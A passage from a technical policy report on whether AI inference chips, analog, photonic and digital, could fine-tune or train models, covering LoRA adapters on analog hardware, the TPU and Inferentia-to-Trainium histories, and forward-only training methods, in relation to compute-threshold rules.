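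Simulations help separate the two explanations because they don't require building a chip. Simulated analog training with digital gradients has reached 123.6 million parameters, about 600 times the size of the phase-change experiment, with a loss 4–7% higher than that of digital training. For this hybrid method, hardware is further behind than the algorithm, and money could probably close much of the difference. Methods that keep the gradient in the array look worse, because they do poorly on larger networks for reasons the IBM team cannot yet explain, and building more chips would not fix that.

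The main doubt about photonic training is whether the gradient will be accurate enough. Larger meshes lose more light and add more errors, and the third pass of the interference method assumes that the mesh loses no light. Measurement errors already noticeably reduced the accuracy of a network with 36 settings. But that chip was a first attempt, and accuracy recovered when the team substituted the correct phases from a simulation, which suggests that more precise phase measurements would help.

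The gap is therefore good evidence that nobody can train a frontier model this way today, but weak evidence that the limit is permanent. If the computation these devices handle grew tenfold every year, going from $3.6 \times 10^{12}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP would take more than 12 years. But growth need not be that steady. Equipment limited the size of the early experiments, and a company with one array that trained reliably could manufacture thousands of copies.

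## Fine-tuning a model after it has been deployed on an inference chip

Adapting an existing model takes much less computation than training one from scratch, so it is probably the first useful kind of training that inference chips will do. However, "fine-tuning" on such a chip can mean three different things:

- loading an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that someone trained on another machine
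- training an adapter on the chip itself
- retraining the model's main weights on the chip

Training an adapter or the main weights on an inference chip counts as training on inference hardware, but loading a finished adapter does not, because the chip only runs it.

### Low-rank adaptation

LoRA, the usual way to make an adapter, freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices beside it:

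$$y = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx.$$

If $W$ is $m$ by $n$, then $A$ is $r$ by $n$ and $B$ is $m$ by $r$. The rank $r$ is small, and $\alpha$ sets the adapter's strength. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 values each. Training adjusts only these 131,072 values, which is 0.78% of the 16.8 million in $W$.

The amount of computation falls much less. With $s = \alpha/r$, the gradients are

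$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = s\,\delta\,(Ax)^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = s\,(B^{\top}\delta)\,x^{\top}.$$

Both take little computation because the matrices are thin. But each layer's $\delta$ depends on the error from the layer above, so training still requires computing $W^{\top}\delta$ with the frozen weights. Of the three large products in a training step, only $\delta x^{\top}$ disappears. The forward and backward products still take $2N$ operations per token each, and the adapter adds about $0.05N$, so the total falls from $6N$ to about $4N$. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for programmers, gives the same ratio, about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning.

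LoRA saves more memory than computation. In a model with 8 billion parameters, FP32 master weights and Adam's two averages take 96 gigabytes. For an adapter with 0.52% as many parameters, they take 0.5 gigabytes. The machine must still hold the frozen weights, which for Llama 3.1 8B take about 15 gigabytes in BF16, according to the user guide of Isambard, a British supercomputing service. An inference chip already holds them, so LoRA suits it better than full fine-tuning does.

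A small adapter can be enough because a model has less to learn in post-training than in pre-training. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* points out that pre-training uses tens of trillions of tokens, while post-training uses smaller datasets on narrower subjects. *Recap* (2025), a summary of the lab's findings, says that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on typical post-training tasks but can run out of capacity on very large datasets.

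### Loading an adapter trained elsewhere

Li, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, put a model's main weights in analog phase-change arrays and its adapters in small digital processors beside them. They trained only the adapters, using a GPU that simulated the chip's noise, which is a form of hardware-aware training. The paper uses the phrase "on-chip adaptation", but the chip just loads the new adapter weights after they have been trained on the GPU.

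The first simulations used MobileBERT, a language model with 25 million parameters. On SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, retraining all the weights and training only adapters gave nearly the same F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer). After one simulated year of drift, full retraining scored 86.59 and the adapters 86.51. Adapter training involved 15 times fewer trainable weights, but GPU memory use fell only from 37.7 to 32.9 gigabytes, and changing the adapters' rank from 1 to 16 barely affected memory use. Most of the memory evidently went to other things, such as simulating the noise and storing each layer's inputs.

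One analog model could also handle eight language tasks by switching between eight adapters. Its average score was 78.8, the same as the digital model's. But on a task about duplicate questions, the analog model scored 86.9 and the digital model 70.2, probably because the two figures use different measures. Without that task, the analog model averaged 77.8 and the digital model 79.9. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the analog model's accuracy was 52.9%, close to guessing, compared with 66.2% for the digital model.

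Larger models of the same family degraded less over ten simulated years of drift. MobileBERT lost nearly 4 points, while BERT-Large, with 334 million parameters, lost 0.48. Llama 3.1 8B lost much more, in a different kind of test. Li, Ferro and colleagues trained a rank-16 adapter for it on a set of instructions and answers, with random errors of 6.7% in the main weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

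| Test | Digital | Analog, no adapter | Analog, with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 78.9 | 29.5 | 67.7 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 94.6 | 42.1 | 80.1 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 73.9 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Average of nine tests | 75.2 | 39.8 | 59.7 |

The adapter recovered a little over half of the average loss. These Llama simulations left out converter errors, so a real chip might do worse. But 6.7% is a lot of noise, and at 4% noise the same model stayed above 75% on HellaSwag.

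Researchers also used reinforcement learning to train an adapter on GSM8K math problems. The method compares 16 answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. At 6.7% noise, nearly all of the model's initial answers were bad, which left little to compare, so the researchers had to lower the noise to 3%. At that level, training raised accuracy from 38.0% to 70.7%, while a digital model with its own adapter improved from 67.6% to 85.1%.

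The adapter depends on the typical noise of a chip design, not on the errors of one chip. One person with a GPU could therefore train an adapter and distribute it to every chip of that type. The Llama adapter is about 84 megabytes at 16 bits per value.

In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas chief executive Ljubisa Bajic writes that HC1, the company's digital chip with a hard-wired model, supports "fine-tuning via low-rank adapters". According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), the chip holds the main weights in read-only memory, with SRAM beside it for the KV cache and adaptations. Neither account mentions training on the chip, so customers probably train adapters on GPUs and load them into the SRAM.

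HC1 should have room for adapters. An 84-megabyte adapter needs about 4 billion transistors at the usual six per SRAM bit, and the chip has 53 billion in all. Changing the main weights requires making a new chip. According to The Next Platform, this involves two layers of metal and takes about two months.

AMD has since bought Taalas, and *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) reports that AMD plans to use Taalas's technology alongside its Instinct GPUs. In such a system, the GPUs could train adapters for the fixed chips if they had their own copy of the weights.

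### Training the adapter on the chip

*Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, October 2026) puts the adapters in analog arrays too. The arrays compute the forward and backward products. Digital circuits add up the gradients over a batch, run the optimizer and keep a running total of the changes not yet written to each adapter weight, as in the phase-change experiment.

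The paper's other main technique deals with inputs that contain a few very large values, which set the range of the DAC and leave little resolution for the rest. The chip can shrink such an input channel and enlarge the matching column of frozen weights by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged. For the adapters, whose weights keep changing, the eight worst channels go through a separate analog path that the simulation treats as having perfect inputs. That assumption is generous, but it has little effect on the results. In one test, rescaling raised the F1 score from 24.5 to 42.0, and the separate path added only another 1.5 points.

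Li, Wu and Chen simulated devices with 100 states, 7-bit DACs and 2% input noise. The table gives F1 scores on general-knowledge questions after training with the AdamW optimizer.

| Model | Perfect inputs, no reshaping | Noisy inputs, no reshaping | Noisy inputs, reshaped | Reshaped, no running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.5 | 31.5 | 43.9 | 30.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.2 | 16.5 | 23.7 | 9.0 |

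Without the running total, training probably didn't change the weights. In that setup, two very different optimizers gave exactly the same scores when the inputs were perfect, which would be unlikely if either had changed the weights. Each update was probably too small to trigger a pulse. A pulse changed a weight by 0.02, while the learning rate started at 0.0001. Adam-type optimizers usually change a weight by no more than about the learning rate per update, so it would take about 200 updates in the same direction to add up to one pulse.

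This also means wear is hardly a problem. Each cell would get at most about 10 pulses over the 2,000 training steps, and resistive cells survive at least a million writes.

The results are promising for the adapters but less so for the analog hardware as a whole, because most of each model stayed digital. In the 8-billion-parameter model, only the attention matrices of the first six blocks, about 3% of the weights, were analog. In the smaller model, about 14% of the weights were analog. If the remaining layers were analog too, their errors would add to the loss. Li, Wu and Chen did not measure speed, energy or behaviour on real devices.

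To compute $W^{\top}\delta$, an analog inference chip would also need the extra converters or switches described earlier. Without them, designers could store a second, transposed copy of every matrix, which would double the number of arrays. A digital processor could do the backward pass instead, but it would need its own copy of the model and would perform half of the $4N$ operations.

Digital devices don't have this difficulty. *An Edge-First Generalized LLM LoRA Fine-Tuning Framework for Heterogeneous GPUs* describes software that trains adapters on the graphics processors of ordinary desktop computers and phones, so someone who wants to adapt a model privately has little reason to wait for an analog chip that can do it.

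### Retraining the main weights

The main weights are harder to retrain in place because each one has to accept small updates. Fagbohungbe, Lammie and colleagues (2025) simulated such retraining for an image transformer with 26.6 million parameters in *Assessing the Performance of Analog Training for Transfer Learning*. They trained the model digitally on CIFAR-10, then converted it to simulated resistive memory with random errors in the weights. They then gave it a new output layer and trained it on two or five classes from CIFAR-100 with the chopped version of Tiki-Taka.

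Digital fine-tuning did about 2% better than analog fine-tuning, and the gap was larger on harder tasks. Analog fine-tuning did better than both analog and digital training from scratch, so the model kept something useful from pre-training. Transfer errors of up to about 15% on the two-class task and 10% on the five-class task did little harm.

This network is about six times as large as the image transformer in the earlier test of chopped Tiki-Taka, but the tasks were very easy. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the harder task, with five classes, had only 2,500 training images. Fagbohungbe and colleagues leave language models for later work. They cite one earlier demonstration of transfer learning on real resistive hardware, which used a three-layer network.

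Fine-tuning causes less of the wear that rules out ordinary resistive memory for pre-training. The instruction tuning of Llama 3.1 8B used at most 106 million tokens. Training on that many tokens would send about 20,000 to 40,000 pulses to the busiest weight cells, at the pulse rates simulated for the Tiki-Taka training algorithm on handwritten digits. Ordinary resistive cells can survive that many pulses. The auxiliary cells that collect gradients would receive 50 million to 420 million, so they would still need a more durable material or capacitors.

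### What fine-tuning can change

An adapter can change a model's tone, answer format and familiarity with a subject, and can improve skills the model partly has. In the digital GSM8K experiment, an adapter with about half a per cent of the model's parameters raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from learning the expected format, because the training rewarded the pattern of reasoning as well as correct answers.

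Fine-tuning can also remove safety training. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in its development, with much less data than pre-training uses, and a small amount of further training can undo this without destroying the model's knowledge. If a chip accepts any adapter, an adapter could remove the safety training even if the chip's main weights can never change. The claim in *AI baked into silicon*, a commentary on hard-wired chips, that buyers of a device with a built-in model are stuck with that model is therefore true only of the main weights. A manufacturer could reduce the risk by making its chips accept only adapters that it has signed.

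Adapters are less suited to adding broad new abilities, which would take more data than they can absorb. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on an inference chip would therefore not turn it into a frontier model, and the argument for compute rules is mainly about frontier development. Adapters may also differ from full fine-tuning in less visible ways. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods leave the weight matrices with very different structures.

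Where the concern is misuse of an existing model, training compute is a poor thing to measure. At $4N$ operations per token, the instruction tuning of Llama 3.1 8B took at most

$$4 \times 8\times10^{9} \times 1.06\times10^{8} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

A threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP is about 3 million times as high. Fine-tuning even Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 55 billion active parameters, on the same amount of text would take only $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. Adding this to the pre-training compute would hardly change the total, so the fine-tuning would also go unnoticed under a rule that counted the two together.

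Lowering the threshold would not help much, because a threshold low enough to cover the Llama run would also cover an enormous amount of ordinary computing. A single GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second could do the run in under two and a half hours, not counting the compute needed to simulate noise.

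## Inference chips whose successors could train

Google, Amazon, Habana and Meta each started with a digital inference chip and had a training chip within about three years. These cases challenge the argument for compute rules, which assumes that inference hardware will stay unable to train. But these companies had left training out of their first chips by choice, to save time and money, whereas analog makers also face noisy memory cells that wear out.

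### Google's first two TPUs

In 2013, Google projected that its data centres would have to double in size if people used voice search for three minutes a day. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip Google built in response, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). To get a chip quickly, the team built it for inference only and bought GPUs for training. They designed, tested and deployed it in 15 months, and it was in service in 2015.

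The first TPU multiplied 8-bit integers in a grid of 256 by 256 units. It had no floating-point arithmetic, which nearly all training used at the time. Leaving it out saved energy and chip area. According to figures that Jouppi and colleagues cite, an 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and area of a 16-bit floating-point one, and an addition a thirteenth of the energy and a thirty-eighth of the area. The chip treated its weights as read-only and applied the nonlinear functions in a fixed circuit. At inference, it was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPUs and CPUs of its day.

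In his talk *Architectures for the AI Era*, lead author Norman Jouppi (2025) said that by late 2014, with the first TPU in fabrication, the team had realised that a shortage of training capacity was holding back new models. People thought a training chip would be too complicated to build, but Google built one. Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) date its deployment to the third quarter of 2017, a little over two years after the first TPU.

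Norrie, Patil and colleagues (2020), in *Google’s Training Chips Revealed*, present the second TPU as a series of edits to the first:

- **Floating-point arithmetic.** The new chip multiplied BF16 numbers and added the products in FP32. Google's software already stored numbers in BF16, so models could train on TPUs, GPUs or ordinary processors with the same results.
- **One shared memory.** The first TPU had separate buffers between its fixed circuits. The second had a single memory that any step could read and write, which suits a backward pass that needs the stored inputs of every layer. In training, such temporary data can take ten times as much space as the weights.
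- **A path for writing weights.** In the first TPU, the external memory fed weights straight into the multiplier grid. In the second, it connected to the general memory system, so the chip could store updated weights as well as load them.
- **Programmable vector circuits.** These replaced the fixed circuit for nonlinear functions, and could compute derivatives and run different optimizers.
- **Transposes.** The multiplier grid could load a matrix in transposed form, as the product $W^{\top}\delta$ requires.
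- **High-bandwidth memory (HBM).** Stacks of memory beside the processor delivered data about 20 times as fast as the first TPU's memory.
- **Links between chips.** Each chip had four links of about 500 gigabits per second, which joined 256 chips into one machine.

The vector circuits soon proved useful when batch normalisation, which speeds up training by rescaling a layer's values, appeared in 2015. The design was already under way, but the team widened the circuits and added an inverse square root to support it. An inference chip is less likely to need such late changes, because its designers know which operations the finished models use.

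The second TPU also had a new compiler, XLA, which translated models into instructions for the chip, decided where to keep each piece of data and spread the work over hundreds of chips. Without the links and this software, the second TPU would have been of little use. Norrie and colleagues estimated that a single chip would have needed 60 to 400 days to train one of Google's production models. With perfect scaling, 256 chips would cut 400 days to less than two.

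Both TPUs multiply in the same way, by holding a block of weights in a grid while inputs stream past, although the second uses smaller grids. Google had to rebuild nearly everything around the multiplier to support training, but it could keep this method of multiplying.

Being able to train is also a long way from being able to train a frontier model. The 256-chip machine had a peak speed of 11.5 petaFLOP per second, so a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would have taken it

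$$\frac{10^{25}}{1.15 \times 10^{16}} \approx 8.7 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 28 years. Jouppi gives over 4 exaFLOP per second for a machine of 8,960 TPU v5p chips, a generation from late 2023. At that peak speed, the same run would take 29 days. It therefore took Google about six years to get from its first training chip to a single machine that could do a run of this size in roughly a month, and real runs are slower than the peak.

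Google deployed another inference chip, TPUv4i, in 2020. Specialising still made sense because fixed weights allow optimisations that don't work in training. But Jouppi and colleagues list the need for floating point in some inference tasks as one of the lessons behind TPUv4i. Supporting it gave inference chips one of the features the first TPU would have needed for training.

### Amazon's Inferentia and Trainium

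Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released an inference chip called Inferentia in 2019. It announced a training chip, Trainium, in late 2020 and planned to release it in the first half of 2021, according to ITPro's *What is AWS Trainium?* But AWS didn't offer a preview until the end of 2021, and it opened Trainium to all customers in 2022, about three years after Inferentia.

Trainium has much the same features that Google added to its second TPU. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn1 Instances for High-Performance Model Training are Now Available* lists BF16 and FP32 arithmetic, 512 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in a server of 16 chips, and fast links between the chips. Trainium also does stochastic rounding in hardware, which AWS says can speed up training by up to 30%.

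In the same year, AWS released a second inference chip, Inferentia2. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, describes it as nearly the same chip as Trainium, with two ports for links instead of four. AWS's *Neuron Hardware* confirms that both chips use the NeuronCore v2 processing core. Gadi Hutt, a director in the division that designs the chips, explained in an interview reproduced by ALLPCB, an electronics site, that Amazon could reuse a similar design and save money on links because a ring of chips is enough for generating text. Training needs more connections so that data passes through fewer chips. The farthest chip is eight steps away in a ring of 16 chips, but only four in a 4 by 4 grid whose edges wrap around, as in a Trainium server.

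The developer Chaim Rand (2023) successfully trained a small image transformer on Inferentia2. Amazon's rental machines with Trainium were faster, but among the two-core machines, Inferentia2 did about 39% more training per dollar. The main restriction he found was in the software, which at the time could run convolutional networks but not train them.

Rand's test is good evidence of what the chip can do, but not of how well it would train a useful model. He measured only speed, and his images were random, so there was nothing to learn. In *AI Model Optimization on AWS Inferentia and Trainium*, he repeated the test with software from September 2024 and raised the speed from 252 to 1,093 images per second, mostly by switching to BF16 and sending data to the chip in larger groups. He left open whether these settings would affect how well a real model learned. A large language model would also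 depend much more on the links that Inferentia2 has fewer of.

Amazon's two product lines have since largely merged. In December 2025, AWS said that customers also used Trainium heavily for inference, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck*. Amazon now describes Trainium as a chip for both training and inference, as Schultz does in *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies*. In August 2026, AWS's documentation still listed only two generations of Inferentia, compared with three of Trainium. Amazon seems to have found that one design could serve both markets, which leaves little reason to sell a chip that only runs models.

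### Makers that followed, stayed or turned back

Habana, an Israeli start-up, moved from inference to training fastest. It released an inference chip, Goya, in 2018 and a training chip, Gaudi, in 2019, so it had probably worked on both at once. Gaudi had BF16 arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory and built-in Ethernet links. Intel bought Habana at the end of 2019 and released a third generation of Gaudi in 2024. In 2025 it dropped its plan to sell Gaudi's intended successor, Falcon Shores.

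Meta announced its first MTIA chip in 2023, for running the models that recommend posts and advertisements. By early 2026 it was training these models on a later version, MTIA 300. The models are much smaller than frontier language models, and Meta has planned the next versions of the chip mainly for inference.

| Maker | First inference chip | First training chip | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
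| Google | TPU, 2015 | TPUv2, 2017 | About 2 years |
| Amazon | Inferentia, 2019 | Trainium, 2022 | About 3 years |
| Habana | Goya, 2018 | Gaudi, 2019 | About 1 year |
| Meta | MTIA, 2023 | MTIA 300, 2026 | About 3 years |

Other makers of digital chips stayed with inference. Groq, whose founder Jonathan Ross had worked on the first TPU, sells a chip called the LPU that keeps weights in SRAM and has no external memory. IBM's NorthPole, presented in 2023, also keeps the whole network in on-chip memory and computes with integers of 8 bits or fewer.

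SRAM doesn't prevent Groq's chip from training, but its small capacity makes training unattractive. The first version holds 230 megabytes. The master weights and optimizer state for a trillion parameters take up 12 terabytes, which would fill about 52,000 of these chips and leave no room for layer inputs. Inference on the same model with 8-bit weights would need about 4,300 chips to hold the weights. A successor could add external memory, but it would give up much of the simplicity that makes the design fast.

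Some companies have moved the other way, from training to inference. Cerebras, which makes a processor the size of a silicon wafer, first sold it for training and opened an inference service in 2024. IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers* reports that AWS will offer Cerebras chips for inference together with Trainium. SambaNova, another start-up that began with training, shifted towards inference in 2025. Cerebras's processor can still train models, but the company followed demand. Demand could likewise keep an analog maker in inference even if it found a way to train.

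These cases show that a line of digital chips can stay "inference only" for as little as one product generation, and the label was never accurate for Inferentia2. The cases are not a random sample, and the four in the table came from large companies or from a start-up that one of them soon bought.

### How far the precedent applies to analog chips

An analog maker could copy most of what Google added. Floating-point circuits for the optimizer, memory for stored inputs, high-bandwidth memory, links and a compiler are all digital, and they would work with an analog array much as they do with a TPU's multipliers. The extra converters or switches for reading the transpose also need no new physics. If nothing else were missing, a well-funded company might need two or three years to add these parts.

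The comparison does not hold for writing weights. The first TPU can replace all 65,536 weights in its grid in 256 clock cycles, or 0.37 microseconds, and can do so indefinitely. A phase-change cell rewritten that often would reach $10^8$ writes in 37 seconds. An analog chip with room for the whole model would write much less often, because it would only have to store the updates, but the uneven pulses, coarse steps and noise described earlier would affect every update. Google never had to solve this problem, because digital memory stored whatever number the chip sent to it.

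In late 2014 Google decided to build a training chip, the second TPU, and had it in service less than three years later. Gokmen and Vlasov proposed training on resistive arrays in 2016, but specialists working with far less money have not turned the idea into a product in the ten years since. The doubts about the second TPU concerned the amount of engineering, which a large team could do, whereas the IBM group's trouble with larger networks is still unexplained.

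The precedent applies best to in-memory chips that store weights in SRAM. If their arithmetic is digital, they are in the same position as the first TPU. EnCharge's chips fit the precedent less closely because their additions are analog. In *The 1000X Play for 2035?*, Kailash Gopalakrishnan, the company's chief technology officer, stresses how close they are to ordinary digital hardware. He says that the chip is not weight-stationary, that software can use it like the matrix units in a GPU, and that its accuracy is identical to that of 8-bit digital arithmetic. If these company claims hold, EnCharge has no problem with wear or uneven pulses, and the remaining question is whether its converters can preserve gradients accurately enough for training.

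Even so, he does not present training as the next product. In the talk, given in 2025 at a workshop on AI hardware for 2035, he describes the current chips as aimed at inference in personal computers and robots. He lists "Extending Analog Computing to Training" among the tasks for the next ten years, along with more efficient memory access and faster links between chips. The list gives no date for a training chip, and it is closer to a research agenda than a schedule, because the workshop was about what research to start now.

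This is only one company's view, but the company has a commercial interest in sounding optimistic, and its type of memory avoids the worst obstacles to training. Makers that use phase-change, resistive or flash cells are further from building chips that can train, and that limit could easily outlast several generations of their inference chips. For SRAM-based designs, it would be a considerable risk to base a rule on the limit for more than a few years.

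## Training that consists mostly of forward passes

A chip that never computes a backward pass can still help train a model, which counts against the fourth premise of the argument for compute rules, that inference hardware adds little to training. Such a chip can estimate gradients from forward passes, generate answers to be scored in reinforcement learning, or generate text to train another model. Estimating gradients from forward passes works for fine-tuning but scales badly to pre-training. In training runs that use reinforcement learning or synthetic data, inference-only machines can already do half or more of the arithmetic.

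### A gradient from two losses

Forward-only (or zeroth-order) methods change all the weights at random, measure the loss, make the opposite change and measure again. If $\theta$ is the list of all $d$ weights, $z$ a random vector of the same length and $\epsilon$ a small number, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{L(\theta + \epsilon z) - L(\theta - \epsilon z)}{2\epsilon}\, z.$$

The fraction is the slope of the loss in the direction $z$. For example, if two weights have a true gradient of $(3, 1)$, then $z = (1, 1)$ gives a slope of 4 and an estimate of $(4, 4)$, and $z = (1, -1)$ gives a slope of 2 and an estimate of $(2, -2)$. Neither estimate is correct, but their average equals the true gradient.

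Each pair of forward passes yields one number, while the gradient has $d$ of them. For an average over $n$ random directions, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, give the expected squared length of the estimate as

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2 = \frac{d + n - 1}{n}\,\|\nabla L\|^2.$$

In the example, the two estimates have squared lengths of 32 and 8, which average 20, twice the true value of 10. With a billion weights and one direction, the average squared length is a billion times too large, and nearly all of the excess is noise. By the standard analysis, the learning rate must then be about a billion times smaller.

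Averaging over more directions reduces the noise, but the number of directions has to grow in proportion to the number of weights. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) concludes that the compute per update grows with the square of model size, because each forward pass also takes longer in a larger model. A model with 100 billion weights would need about 100 billion directions just to make the error as small as the gradient itself.

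### Fine-tuning without a backward pass

Fine-tuning is much easier than the formula suggests. MeZO, a method by Malladi and colleagues, regenerates $z$ from a random seed instead of storing it, so it uses no more memory than inference. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples per task. MeZO came within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. On SQuAD, MeZO scored 84.7 and ordinary fine-tuning 84.9, but on a small test of textual inference the scores were 69.6 and 83.9. MeZO also improved models of up to 66 billion parameters.

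"Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes" explains this by proposing that the loss around a pre-trained model curves sharply in only a few directions, and that the slowdown depends on the number of those directions instead of on the number of parameters, $d$. The paper assumes this curvature for large models because measuring it would have taken too much compute. The explanation fits another of the paper's findings, that MeZO works only when a prompt makes the task resemble the text the model was pre-trained on.

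MeZO took 20,000 steps where ordinary fine-tuning took 625. Each MeZO step uses two forward passes, which take $4N$ operations per token instead of $6N$, so with equal batches MeZO would do about 21 times as much arithmetic. At 30 billion parameters it still used half the GPU-hours, because each step ran 7.74 times as fast on an eighth as many GPUs. Malladi and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the software. In *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) beat MeZO with less compute by using many directions per step and far fewer steps.

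Evolution strategies, a closely related method, test a population of randomly changed models and move the weights towards the changes that scored well. Because they need only a score, they can learn from whether an answer was right. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied them to seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using a population of only 30. The models were trained on Countdown, a task that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 8.1% to 61.2%. With the same number of evaluated samples, it reached at most 51.3% using GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question.

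That lead over GRPO has not held up well. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that evolution strategies came within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO at comparable compute but did not beat it, and suggests that the earlier GRPO runs may have used a weaker implementation or worse settings. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites evidence that evolution strategies also make small models forget more of their other abilities. Still, evolution strategies come close to GRPO without a backward pass, which is a considerable result.

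The remaining problem was speed, since every member of the population needs its own weights. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, solved this with a method called EGGROLL, which builds each random change from two vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$(W + \sigma\,ab^{\top})\,x = Wx + \sigma\,a\,(b^{\top}x).$$

All members of the population share the matrix $W$, and each adds a correction that takes little compute. EGGROLL trained at up to 91% of the speed of plain inference. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35%, compared with 23% for GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on 32 GPUs for 12 hours rose from 13% to 30% on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition. Both were RWKV models, which are recurrent and have no growing KV cache, so they leave more memory for the population than transformers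 do. On Qwen transformers, EGGROLL performed about as well as GRPO.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that these simple changes add only 0.098% to the variance of the estimate for a matrix 4,096 wide. Their variant evaluates each direction once instead of twice. Models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters trained with it scored 2.9 to 14.1 percentage points higher on GSM8K than with EGGROLL in the same training time.

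### Pre-training without a backward pass

Training from scratch can't rely on a loss that earlier training has already shaped. In *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried a MeZO-style method on an untrained model with 355 million parameters. Its loss stalled near 8.5, compared with about 10.8 for uniform guessing. Ordinary training with AdamW, a variant of Adam, reached a loss below 3.0 in the same number of steps. The typical cosine between the method's gradient estimate and the true gradient was about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, or 0.00004, where $d$ is the number of parameters. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

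Very large populations do better but take much more compute. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small recurrent network, with 6 layers of width 256 and 8-bit integer weights, to 3.40 bits per byte of text (lower is better). A transformer of the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step, reached 3.58. EGGROLL needed over a million perturbed copies of the network per update and about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer. The comparison also favors EGGROLL, because the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent, which usually works less well for transformers than Adam.

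Another approach is to divide the model. In the sharding study, Chaubard and colleagues trained separate experts on separate clusters of text, so that the noise depended on the size of one expert. With 8.44 million parameters and about 150 GPU-hours, two experts reached a loss of 1.76 nats per byte. Undivided models reached 2.00 to 2.11, and the study's reproduction of EGGROLL reached 2.21. However, the experts do not learn shared representations, and a trillion-parameter model is about 120,000 times as large as the one tested.

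Ma and colleagues found a more modest use for forward passes in pre-training, which is to estimate how sharply the loss curves along each weight. Inference machines make these estimates while a training machine computes exact gradients. The estimates affect only the size of each weight's step, so a bad estimate cannot reverse the step's direction. On a 770-million-parameter model, this method reached the loss of a 20,000-step AdamW run in 3.9 hours, compared with 7.5 hours for AdamW.

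However, the team emulated the inference machines on the same eight H100 GPUs that did the training. Each step used 1,024 extra forward evaluations. If each of those covered as many tokens as the training batch, together they would take about 341 times the arithmetic of the training step. The method therefore makes sense only if that compute would otherwise sit idle. There may be plenty of idle compute, since Ma and colleagues cite a report by the company Cast AI that GPUs in tens of thousands of production clusters averaged 5% utilisation.

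### The same methods on analog chips

None of these language-model studies used analog hardware, though Ranjan and colleagues' simulated photonic network learned from similar estimates. The effects of noise and slow writing can only be worked out roughly.

Noise matters because the method subtracts two nearly equal losses. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and a gradient of length 1, they typically differ by 0.002. If random read noise still shifts each loss by 0.01 after averaging over the batch, the error in the difference is about 0.014, seven times the signal. Averaging about 50 repetitions would reduce the error to the size of the signal. Errors that stay fixed after programming do less harm because they are the same in both passes, so the gradient estimate is for the weights actually on the chip.

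MeZO also changes every weight four times per step, or 80,000 times over 20,000 steps. Phase-change cells would survive that many writes, but they cannot be programmed accurately enough for such small changes. On IBM's Hermes chip, the programming error is at least 1.4% of the largest weight in a column. If that weight is 0.2, the error is at least 0.0028, nearly three times a perturbation of 0.001. The 80,000 rewrites would also take six days, because giving 13 billion cells ten 50-nanosecond pulses each, 1,000 cells at a time, takes 6.5 seconds. Qiu and colleagues' version has the same problem, because it perturbs and restores every weight for each of the 30 members.

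EGGROLL suits analog chips far better. The array can hold $W$ while digital circuits compute the correction, which adds about 0.05% to the arithmetic for a matrix 4,096 wide. $W$ changes only once per update, or 260 times in Sarkar and colleagues' GSM8K run with a 7-billion-parameter model. For each member of the population, combining its changes into the update takes about as much arithmetic as one token's forward pass, which adds about 0.1% when answers are 1,000 tokens long. The updates would still be too small for analog cells to record directly, so a digital memory would have to hold master weights. It wouldn't need to store layer inputs, though, because there is no backward pass.

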